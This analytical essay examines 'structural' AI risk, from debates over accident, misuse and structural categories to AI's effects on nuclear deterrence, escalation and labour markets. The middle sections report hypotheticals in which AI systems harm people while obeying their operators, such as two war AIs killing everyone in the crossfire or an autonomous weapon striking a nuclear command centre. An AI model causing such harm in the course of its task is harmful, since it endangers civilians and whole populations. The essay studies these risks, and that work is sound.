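Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the words seemed to him to have the opposite effect. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if the situation was at fault rather than any particular person or organisation. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think that developers need only be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

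Both men have a point about the language, because people use "accident" in both ways. Law has finer distinctions. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed five levels of culpability:

| Level | What the person knew or wanted |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance of harm |
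| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

On this scale, Uber's decision to disable Volvo's brake without fully replacing it looks like recklessness if the people responsible understood the danger, and negligence if they didn't but should have. The NTSB did not decide which it was, because its investigations do not determine fault or legal liability.

The scale helps with Krueger's complaint because it includes harm that someone foresaw but did not want. It is little help in identifying structural risk, because it grades one person's state of mind at a time, and incentives can operate at every level of the scale. A manager may be reckless because the market rewards it, and a careful manager may lose business to a reckless rival. We can hold a person responsible and also ask why so many people in the same position behave badly.

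Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, preferred to define an accident as any bad outcome that results from an AI doing something its designers never wanted. But in the discussion under Krueger's post, he described a case that this definition leaves out. Two countries at war each have a powerful AI system that tries to win as its generals wish, and the two systems kill everyone in the crossfire. Neither system has disobeyed, and neither side has to be a "bad actor". Byrnes agreed with Krueger that accidents and misuse do not cover all the possibilities.

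### How later classifications drew the line

By 2022, some researchers used the three categories as a standard list. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) wrote that AI can cause "accident, misuse, and structural risks" and cited a separate source for each, using the Lawfare article for structural risks. Schuett worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the list was still being used close to where it originated. He did not define structural risk or present it as a perspective.

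Other writers used both senses at once. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) called structural risks "a distinct category" but also wrote that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He divided structural risks into three groups. In the first, an existing structure leads to a dangerous use of AI, as when economic or geopolitical competition pushes a developer to release an unsafe model. In the second, an AI system changes its surroundings, as he believes social media algorithms have done by making politics more extreme. The third group consists of feedback loops, in which each change makes the other worse.

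The feedback loops are a useful addition, because an arms race has no obvious starting point. But Kilian's category is very broad. It includes the use of AI to design a biological weapon, which is a clear case of misuse, and he acknowledged that all general-purpose technologies have indirect effects of the kind he described. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) uses the term in the same two ways. It calls one particular danger "a current structural risk", but says the purpose of a structural perspective is to recognize that risks have many connected causes and may depend on one another.

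*The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classifies risks from other documents by cause but has no category for structural causes. Its coders record whether a human or an AI caused each risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment, and they can answer "other" to each question. Of 16 documents near the end of one version of its list, 15 contained risks that the coders had marked as "other" for both the responsible entity and the intent. These documents don't necessarily all describe structural risks, since "other" also covers cases in which a source document was vague. But "other" is also the best available answer for harm that comes from competition, because the only alternatives for the responsible entity are a human and an AI.

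Google DeepMind came closest to turning the counterfactual test into a definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., April 2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The paper then largely sets these risks aside and concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which a developer can do more about by technical means. That focus is reasonable for a technical paper, but it means that the company's strategy relied little on the definition, so the researchers had little need to test it on difficult cases.

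Official documents mostly use the word "systemic" rather than "structural". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for broad effects on society, which classifies risks by the kind of harm, not by its cause. Harm from a faulty system would therefore count as a malfunction, even if competition led the company to release it.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses "systemic risk" differently. It means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models that significantly affects the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model is among these if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Such a risk may come from a single company's model, for example if a terrorist uses it to build a weapon. The "systemic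 risks" Dafoe described in 2018 came from the interaction of many agents and did not require an especially powerful model.

### Which definition works best?

The literature contains three main ways to decide whether a risk is structural. The simplest, roughly the one Askell and colleagues used in 2019, is to call a risk structural if it is neither an accident nor misuse. The result depends on what "accident" means. If it means harm that nobody could have foreseen, as Krueger feared, nearly every instance of corporate carelessness counts as structural. If it means any outcome that nobody wanted, even a war between two armies that follow their orders may be an accident, and almost no risks are structural. The definition works better if an accident requires an AI system to behave in a way that its makers or users did not intend.

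DeepMind's definition avoids that difficulty by requiring that no change in one agent could have prevented the harm. But whether a harm meets this requirement depends heavily on how many agents there are. One coal-burning town among ten can remove only a tenth of the damage to the valley, whereas one of two great powers in a crisis may be able to prevent a war by declining to attack. Read strictly, the definition could exclude the conflicts for which Zwetsloot and Dafoe developed their argument. It also excludes most problems that a government could solve with a new law, unless we don't count the government as an agent.

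The test also includes too much if it is applied without DeepMind's separate category for misuse. If thousands of criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent messages, stopping one of them will hardly change the risk, so the test would count the risk as structural even though every one of them is misusing AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remark about well-intentioned and competent decision-makers suggests a better test. A risk is more structural the more likely it is that other competent, well-meaning people would produce the same harm if they replaced the people involved and faced the same incentives. This is close to how Clarke and Whittlestone define a structural cause, and it gives sensible answers in the cases below.

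| Case | Is it neither an accident nor misuse? | Would the risk stay the same if one agent acted differently? | Would well-meaning replacements probably do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten towns burning coal | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| War in 1914, if timetables trapped the leaders | Yes | No, since one great power could have held back | Yes |
| Fraud by thousands of criminals using AI | No | Yes | No |
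| The Uber crash | No | No | Partly |

The replacement test makes structure a matter of degree, so it supports Clarke and Whittlestone's view that structure is mainly a perspective. It is also hard to apply, because we have to know what incentives people faced and how much those incentives influenced them. In the Uber case, the official findings came twenty months after the crash and considerably changed the account of what happened, and the motives remain uncertain. It is easy to blame "the system" after a disaster, and the best check is to look for people who faced the same pressures and behaved better.

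A narrower category is still useful for finding out whether AI could do serious harm even if every system obeyed its operator and nobody was malicious. Answering that question requires cases that involve neither an accident nor misuse. The Uber crash, the most detailed case in the Lawfare article, doesn't qualify, because Uber's software failed to recognise a woman crossing the road and better software would probably have stopped the car.

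## How could AI make rivalry between states less stable?

The best-developed example of structural risk is the danger that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. This danger depends on what a state's leaders would fear if AI helped rivals find its nuclear weapons. It is a clearer example than the Uber crash because it could arise without faulty software or a careless employee.

### Why deterrence depends on weapons that survive

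A state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. In a nuclear rivalry, that threat is credible only if the state could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, which strategists call second-strike capability. When both sides have this capability, a surprise attack is suicidal, but if one side loses it, the other might hope to start a nuclear war and survive.

For much of the Cold War, reinforced silos protected missiles well. Silos became easier to destroy as missiles became more accurate. As Geist and Lohn (2018) explain in the RAND Corporation paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, the United States, Russia and China therefore put weapons on submarines or mobile launchers, which an attacker has to find first.

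AI might make the nuclear forces a state would use to retaliate easier to find. Satellites, drones and undersea sensors produce more data than people can examine, and a machine-learning system might pick out a missile launcher among ordinary lorries or combine faint signals from several sensors. In a 2018 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe added that hypersonic missiles would leave less time between an enemy launch and the decision whether to retaliate.

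### When it pays to strike first

A state that wants only to defend itself might still attack. Suppose, for illustration, that two nuclear states are in a crisis. Each loses nothing if they stay at peace and 100 if the other strikes first. A state that strikes first loses 95 if its rival's arsenal survives, because the rival hits back, and 60 if the arsenal is destroyed, because even a one-sided nuclear war is terrible.

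A state that waits can expect to lose 100 multiplied by the chance that its rival attacks. It therefore does better to strike first if it puts that chance above 95 per cent when the rival's arsenal would survive, but above only 60 per cent when it would not. Suppose its leaders put the chance at 70 per cent:

| | Rival's arsenal would survive | Rival's arsenal would not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of waiting | 70 | 70 |
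| Cost of striking first | 95 | 60 |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Strike |

In the right-hand column, the leaders strike even though they want nothing from their rival, no machine has failed, and nobody has misused one. Other leaders with the same beliefs would face the same choice.

If the rival does the same calculation and realises that the other side's threshold has fallen from 95 to 60 per cent, it has more reason to expect an attack, and so to attack first. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, described this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

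If AI exposes only the weaker state's weapons, the stronger state's threshold falls to 60 per cent, while the weaker state's stays at 95 because its rival's arsenal would survive. The weaker state gains little from an all-out first strike, but it has good reason to make its weapons quicker to fire. Geist and Lohn saw signs of this in Russia, which was investing again in large missiles in fixed silos. They thought Russian leaders doubted that their mobile missiles would survive and were preparing to launch during an American attack rather than after it. This would leave them less time to discover that a warning was false.

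A first strike can appeal to leaders who aren't sure it would work. If they think it has an even chance of destroying the rival's arsenal, its expected loss is 77.5, halfway between 60 and 95, and the threshold is 77.5 per cent. Modest progress in sensing, or an exaggerated belief in it, can therefore matter. But all these thresholds are high, so exposed weapons give a state little reason to attack in ordinary times. They become dangerous mainly in a crisis, when leaders already think war is likely. The example also leaves out a frightened government's options besides waiting or attacking, such as moving its missiles or negotiating.

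### The security dilemma

This fear is an extreme case of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The other states respond by arming, and the first state may end up in more danger than before, even if nobody planned to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis examined why states often fail to cooperate even when they would all benefit.

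Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, because a state can then protect itself without threatening its neighbours. It is also milder when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, because a peaceful state can then show that it is peaceful. The dilemma is most severe when neither condition holds.

AI-assisted surveillance could weaken both conditions. It helps an attacker find targets, and a sensor network looks much the same whether its owner wants warning of an attack or intends to launch one. In Geist and Lohn's example, the United States was interested in tracking a minor nuclear power's mobile missiles, and Russia and China feared that the same technology could mature into a threat to their own forces. An American promise to use it only against the smaller country would be hard to verify.

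In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan named a similar problem in computer networks. A government that wants early warning of a cyberattack may break into a rival's networks. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it can't easily tell whether the purpose was to watch or to sabotage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported a common worry that AI would strengthen attackers in cyberspace more than defenders. Such an advantage would increase the pressure on states to break into each other's networks early and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

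### Does more investment help attackers or defenders?

That worry assumes that AI favours attack. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens as both sides invest more in a conflict. They built simple mathematical models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, increasing investment favoured attackers when investment was low enough and defenders when it was high enough.

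A simplified calculation, again only illustrative, shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find each one. The attackers succeed if they find at least one flaw that the defenders have missed. More investment makes both sides better at searching.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
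| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Attackers benefit at first, because they begin to find flaws while defenders still miss most of them, but defenders benefit later, when they find nearly everything attackers could use. AI that makes searching for flaws easier for both sides might therefore make networks less secure for some years and more secure afterwards. We can't tell from the models how long the dangerous period would last, or whether states would get through it without a war. The models also don't cover the search for submarines, where better sensors compete with better ways of hiding.

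*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper that Dafoe co-wrote, challenges the assumption that states always do worse as attacking gets easier. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has an intermediate one. In the latter case, they must arm heavily to deter each other, and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker and to use fewer resources, though a quick nuclear war could still kill millions of people.

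### Could anyone find the hidden weapons?

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technology was already making nuclear arsenals vulnerable. They summarised their case in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. They concluded that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos.

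A strike on that scale would have to be very reliable. If each warhead independently has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, one warhead per silo leaves about 20 of the 200 intact, and two per silo leave about 2. Even with three per silo, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one missile survives.

Lieber and Press thought that better sensors were also making mobile missiles and submarines harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled greatly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017, the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could process the data faster. AI was only one of the advances they listed as compounding the effects of accuracy and sensing, so their evidence shows a general trend in military technology more than an effect of AI. They also thought the United States would benefit from being able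 to destroy enemy arsenals, for example by protecting American cities if deterrence failed.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, reviewed the 2017 article by Lieber and Press on which the brief is based. Ludvik agreed about the trend but thought they might have slightly exaggerated the danger to mobile missiles and submarines. Lieber and Press had mapped how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, and acknowledged in a footnote that the results did not apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China. For submarines, they had to argue from the vulnerability of the Soviet fleet during the Cold War, because navies keep their capabilities secret. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected more strongly that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines were threatened.

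An attacker that finds a mobile launcher may still miss it, because the launcher can drive away while the missile is in the air. Geist and Lohn used a RAND model to estimate how many warheads an attacker would need to cover the area a launcher might have reached. For a ten-minute flight, it would take three of the larger American submarine warheads or five of the smaller ones per launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested that states could make a verifiable agreement not to station such weapons within a certain distance of each other's launchers, which wouldn't require limits on AI itself.

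Missile submarines would be even harder to find and destroy. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explained that an attacker would have to detect an object underwater, confirm that it is a missile submarine, keep track of it, and bring a weapon within range. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, so it would take a great many to cover even a small part of the ocean. Radio hardly works underwater, and the surface relays that drones would need are easy to jam. The submarine's own side could also use decoys or destroy the drones. A disarming strike would have to succeed against every submarine in the fleet at nearly the same time.

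Horowitz and colleagues also pointed out that one missed weapon could destroy a city, so even a small chance of retaliation might be enough to deter an attack. History gives this some support. According to Ludvik, great powers have several times considered disarming attacks on small nuclear states whose arsenals might not have survived, but didn't carry one out in any of these crises. He attributed this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. But there are few cases, and we can't infer from them how leaders would behave if a disarming attack looked more likely to succeed.

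### What leaders believe

All these objections concern what AI can really do, but Geist and Lohn argued that its effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do. A tracking system that almost works could be more dangerous than one that works, and a rival may take precautions even against one that doesn't work at all.

The paper is based on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. At the first, in Santa Monica, 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers, worked through scenarios such as the collapse of a US–Russian arms treaty and a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The second, in San Francisco, had 19 participants, including prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories. At the third, near Washington, 15 participants, some of them from the army, the Pentagon and the State Department, discussed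 how policymakers might respond.

The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely damage nuclear stability by 2040, but they disagreed about how and why. Geist and Lohn sorted their views into three camps:

- **Complacents** thought that tracking every launcher or advising on nuclear escalation would remain too hard for AI, mainly because data would be scarce and decoys effective.
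- **Alarmists** thought that AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it worked badly, because rivals would fear it. Some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision.
- **Subversionists** concentrated on how easily an enemy could fool an AI system. This might reassure a state that its missiles could stay hidden, but it might also persuade an aggressor that it could hide a first strike.

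In San Francisco, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's launchers. A second group, which included a leading expert on generating fake data to deceive neural networks, disagreed. The nuclear experts were more impressed by AI than at least some AI researchers were. Geist and Lohn warned that the AI researchers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have underrepresented the complacent view. The opinions of a few dozen people in 2017 are also weak evidence about 2040. The workshops are more useful for the mechanisms participants described than for their agreement that the risk was serious.

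### Escalation faster than people can manage

A war could also escalate because events move too quickly for governments to direct them, as Dafoe warned in his agenda. This operational loss of control, like the flash crash or the episodes Danzig expected, could happen even if every weapon operated as instructed.

Horowitz and colleagues described how non-nuclear weapons might make rivalry between states less stable. A force that lets machines make tactical decisions can act faster than one that waits for people, so its opponent has to automate too. They noted that reacting faster might help one side deter an attack and give its leaders time to think, but could be harmful if both sides reacted at machine speed. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions to keep up.

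Such a war could become nuclear in at least two ways. A government that expects to lose within hours, or can't tell whether it is losing, may threaten or use nuclear weapons while it still can. Or an autonomous weapon may hit a command centre that the attacker regards as a legitimate conventional target but that also controls the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy might then conclude that a nuclear attack had begun, even though the weapon did what its operator wanted.

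The two dangers reinforce each other if, as Horowitz and colleagues expected, states accept riskier forms of automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", that would have launched missiles automatically if it lost contact with the political leadership after an attack. It seems the Soviets instead chose Perimetr, a version that kept a person in the launch process.

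Russia later designed Status-6, a nuclear-armed torpedo, in response to American missile defences. It would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If Russia couldn't recall it, the two governments might agree to stop fighting while a nuclear weapon was still on its way.

### How AI might help, and where the question stands

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that did not exist. Better analysis of sensor data might prevent some false alarms, and clear information about an adversary's forces could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was under way. One group at the RAND workshops suggested an AI system might monitor an arms control treaty and rule on violations without human input. But Geist and Lohn thought better intelligence would reduce tension only if all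 the rivals had it, their intentions were peaceful and their confidence in the system was justified. They also reported that participants expected the greatest danger just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its limits.

The debate over automating nuclear command continues, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out both sides. Supporters say an automated system could guarantee retaliation even after a strike had crippled a country's command network, and that AI could make early warning more accurate. Critics reply that early-warning systems have raised false alarms before and that automation has failed in other fields.

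Governments have given the critics some support. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't rule out using AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. Geist and Lohn expected that once AI performed well in war games, leaders would give its advice at least as much weight as that of human advisers, although success in war games would not show that AI could be trusted in a nuclear crisis.

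The vulnerability of submarines remains uncertain because the best evidence is secret. The United States and Britain are building new missile submarines meant to serve for decades, which suggests their governments expect the boats to stay hidden. This isn't strong evidence, since navies have their own reasons to want submarines and the alternatives may be no safer.

Communication between rivals may be easier to improve than the safety of their arsenals. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel can't keep submarines hidden, but it might change what leaders expect. In the example above, a call that lowered a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 70 to 50 per cent would make waiting the better choice even if both arsenals were exposed. But the leader would have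 to believe the caller, and a state planning a surprise attack would offer the same reassurance.

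## Why did the agendas count job losses and shifts of power as structural?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought AI could also do structural harm in peacetime, through ordinary business incentives. They thought it would lead to monopoly if it gave big companies increasing returns to scale, making them more efficient as they grew. It would displace workers if it made machines a more attractive substitute for them, and it would erode privacy if it made personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell.

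Dafoe's 2018 agenda adds surveillance, persuasion and repression to these harms. Dafoe explains the mechanisms only briefly, so the details often come from the economists he cites.

### Why the labour share might fall

The labour share is the part of a country's income that people earn by working rather than by owning things. Dafoe wrote that it was already falling, that AI would probably make it fall further, and that with human-level AI it should keep shrinking. He expected inequality to rise because people own capital, such as machines, buildings and shares, much less equally than they earn wages.

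Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explained the mechanism with a simple model. An economy produces output Y from capital K and labour, and machines can do anything a human worker can. Total labour is therefore human labour H plus machine labour M:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Employers pay each unit of labour what one more unit would add to output. When they add machine labour, labour becomes more plentiful and capital relatively scarcer, so wages fall and the return to capital rises. Korinek and Stiglitz proved that, if doubling all inputs doubles output, a small addition of machine labour makes existing owners of capital gain exactly what existing labour loses. The new machine's earnings are in addition to this transfer.

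For example, suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and total labour. The economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 of human labour, and then companies add 300 units of machine labour. Later, people invest until capital has grown as much as labour.

| | Before | After companies add machines | After capital catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Human plus machine labour | 100 | 400 | 400 |
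| Output | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Total human wages | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Income from capital and machines | 50 | 175 | 350 |
| Human labour share | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Wages halve at first, although output doubles. They recover once capital catches up, but labour's share of income doesn't. If the richest tenth receive 30 per cent of wages and 70 per cent of the income from capital and machines, their share of all income rises from 50 to 65 per cent.

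Korinek and Stiglitz thought the last column would not be too bad for workers, provided that workers care about their absolute rather than relative income. They were more worried about resources in fixed supply, such as land. If land limits growth, its owners eventually take the gains and real wages fall. Workers may also have to pay more for housing, even if their wages keep up with the price of manufactured goods.

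In the model, the winners gain more than the losers lose, so a government could tax the winners and leave everyone better off. Korinek and Stiglitz favoured taxes on land and on windfall gains from existing capital because these don't discourage production. An individual employer can't achieve the same result by refusing to automate, since competitors with lower costs may take its customers.

Dafoe described AI risks as negative externalities, and Korinek and Stiglitz applied the same idea to falling wages. Economists usually don't consider a price change inefficient just because some people lose from it, since others gain as much. But Korinek and Stiglitz argued that people would have insured themselves against such a change, if they could, before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators. No market offers this insurance, so redistribution partly makes up for its absence.

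Korinek and Stiglitz gave a historical example in which even the winners from new technology might end up worse off. Better farming methods in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries reduced food prices and farmers' incomes. Many farmers could not afford to move to the cities, because their farms had lost value and lenders would not finance the move. Farmers also bought fewer manufactured goods, which hurt urban workers. Korinek and Stiglitz offered this as one interpretation of the Great Depression, though many economists give more weight to failures of banking and monetary policy.

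### Why the job forecasts differed

Dafoe gave no figures for future job losses, but in a footnote he pointed to a review of the forecasts and named three prominent ones. In one, *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2017) warned that 47 per cent of US jobs were at risk of automation. In another, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) put 14 per cent of jobs across 32 countries at high risk. Both pairs counted a job as high-risk if they put its probability of automation above 70 per cent.

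The difference arises mainly because Frey and Osborne assessed whole occupations. They asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over, and used a statistical model to extend the answers to 702. Nedelkoska and Quintini used a survey of what individual workers did, which varies a good deal among people with the same job title. Suppose half of all bookkeepers spend much of their time advising clients and face a 60 per cent risk, while the other half face an 84 per cent risk. The average is 72 per cent, so a study of occupations counts every bookkeeper as high-risk, but a study of individual jobs counts only half.

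The two studies also covered different countries, and both estimated what machines could do, not how many people would be out of work. Korinek and Stiglitz warned against assuming that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, because new technology also creates income that can support new ones. They expected lasting unemployment only if something stopped wages from adjusting, and temporary unemployment if machines replaced workers faster than they could find other jobs.

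### What employment data show so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early signs of displacement in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as in the others, there would have been 110 young workers in them at the end for every 100 at the start. There were 89, or 19 per cent fewer. In July 2025 the gap was 15 per cent.

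Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Base pay hardly changed, which is compatible with Korinek and Stiglitz's point that jobs may disappear when wages don't adjust. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

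There are several reasons not to attribute the whole gap to AI:

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. In a comparison of the most and least exposed groups, controlling for education cut the estimated effect from 18 percentage points to 9. The lower figure is better if graduates' prospects worsened for some other reason. If AI hurts graduates because it can do what they learned at university, the control removes part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.
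- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations grew unusually fast in 2020. Since then their relative position has fallen by about 30 points, of which 13 only reversed that boom.
- **The sample.** In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points, which could easily be chance. It was 13 points in the ADP data over the same period. The two sources agreed much better about professional, information and financial services.

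In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that estimates allowing for changes in each company's overall hiring had become more sensitive to technical choices. They said they could not yet tell definitively whether AI was the cause.

The main rival explanation is remote work. Companies may be less willing to hire beginners whom they have to train at a distance, and many jobs that can be done from home are also exposed to AI. In *The broken ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the two causes using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they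 considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming pointed out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also linked remote work to unemployment among young graduates and concluded that AI did not explain its rise.

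In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and their estimate fell only from 18 points to 15. They also found the pattern in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible with the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring.

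The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, which cover far more people and several countries, but profiles depend on what users choose to write. ADP's payroll records are more reliable about who has a job, but they overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. It is hard to say which source gives a better picture of the whole economy.

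Another objection is that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people who didn't go to university, even though their jobs are considerably less exposed to AI than graduates' jobs, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. The institute concluded that AI was probably not behind the weak labour market. This is good evidence that something else has hurt young workers in general, but AI could still have made things worse in particular occupations.

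Most of these studies compare jobs by their estimated exposure to AI, not by how much employers use it. They can show that two groups of occupations have diverged, but not why. They also can't show how many jobs AI has eliminated, because nearly half of the ADP divergence comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*, which announced Lambert and Schindler's findings, calls for detailed data on AI adoption in workplaces to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Even with such data, comparisons would be difficult because companies that choose to adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

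None of this directly tests Dafoe's prediction about the labour share. Young workers could lose jobs while older ones earned more, leaving labour's total share unchanged. The labour share could also fall even if everyone kept their jobs, as in the last column of the example above.

### Concentrated markets and rival governments

Dafoe expected AI to favour companies that were already large. A good AI product attracts customers, their data improves the product, and the improvement attracts more customers. AI services are also expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer. A few firms might therefore capture most of the profits, even if they competed fairly.

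He supported this by claiming that the world effectively had one search engine, one social network and one online marketplace. He was exaggerating, since his next chapter noted that China kept out Google and Facebook. Returns to scale may favour a few companies, but governments can still make sure that one of them is domestic.

Dafoe thought such "superstar firms" were plausibly a cause of the falling labour share, because they pay out a smaller share of their income in wages. Suppose that ordinary companies spend 70 per cent of the value they add on wages and superstar firms spend 40 per cent. If superstar firms grow from a tenth of the economy to four tenths, the labour share falls from 67 to 58 per cent, although no company has changed the share it spends on wages.

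Countries without an AI industry worried that they would miss the most profitable part of the new economy. Dafoe expected some of them to respond with "AI nationalism", in which governments spend heavily to develop AI at home and support national champions. If a market has room for only a few profitable companies, a subsidy may determine which country gets one. But if several governments reason this way, they may spend more on subsidies than the winners earn. Dafoe was unsure whether a country such as Canada could keep the benefits of its investment, or whether its best researchers would leave for Silicon Valley.

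Voters might add to the pressure. Dafoe cited research finding that Europeans more exposed to automation were more likely to support nationalist and radical-right parties, and that American districts more exposed to it gave Donald Trump more support in 2016. These are correlations, and places more exposed to automation differ from others in many other ways. Dafoe also pointed to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. The Eisenhower administration didn't want a space race and tried to play down the satellite, but public alarm changed American technology policy within months.

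Governments might also compete to tax AI companies less. Suppose two countries each tax profits of 100 at 30 per cent and collect 30. If one cuts its rate to 20 per cent and attracts all the other's companies, it collects 40 and its rival collects nothing. If the rival matches the cut, each collects only 20. Both governments then have less money for the remedy Korinek and Stiglitz proposed, compensating displaced workers.

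Dafoe asked whether countries could negotiate a global tax system to prevent this, or whether AI companies were too tied to particular places for the problem to arise. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals. But in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals, which include many of the largest AI companies, from central parts of the agreement.

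### Rulers who no longer need soldiers' consent

Dafoe feared that power would shift towards governments partly because people already reveal so much about their behaviour and their friends through emails, searches and phone locations. AI could make it cheap to analyse this information for a whole population, and face recognition and lie detection could provide more of it. A government could then find opposition groups early and disrupt them, or aim persuasive messages at the people most likely to join.

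Autonomous weapons would remove another obstacle to repression. A dictator who wants to crush a protest normally needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out. Dafoe pointed out that their consent has historically been one check on leaders, and that a dictator with autonomous weapons could do without it.

This check is real but unreliable. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament, which a crowd was defending. Commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing, but other officers obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

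The more reliably a weapon obeys its operator, the less a ruler has to fear a refusal, so better engineering would not restore the check on the ruler's power. Some people would still have to maintain and supply the weapons, and they could refuse, but a ruler might find it easier to pay or threaten a few technicians than a whole army. Later writers extended this reasoning to the economy, arguing that people may lose influence in general once those in power no longer need their work.

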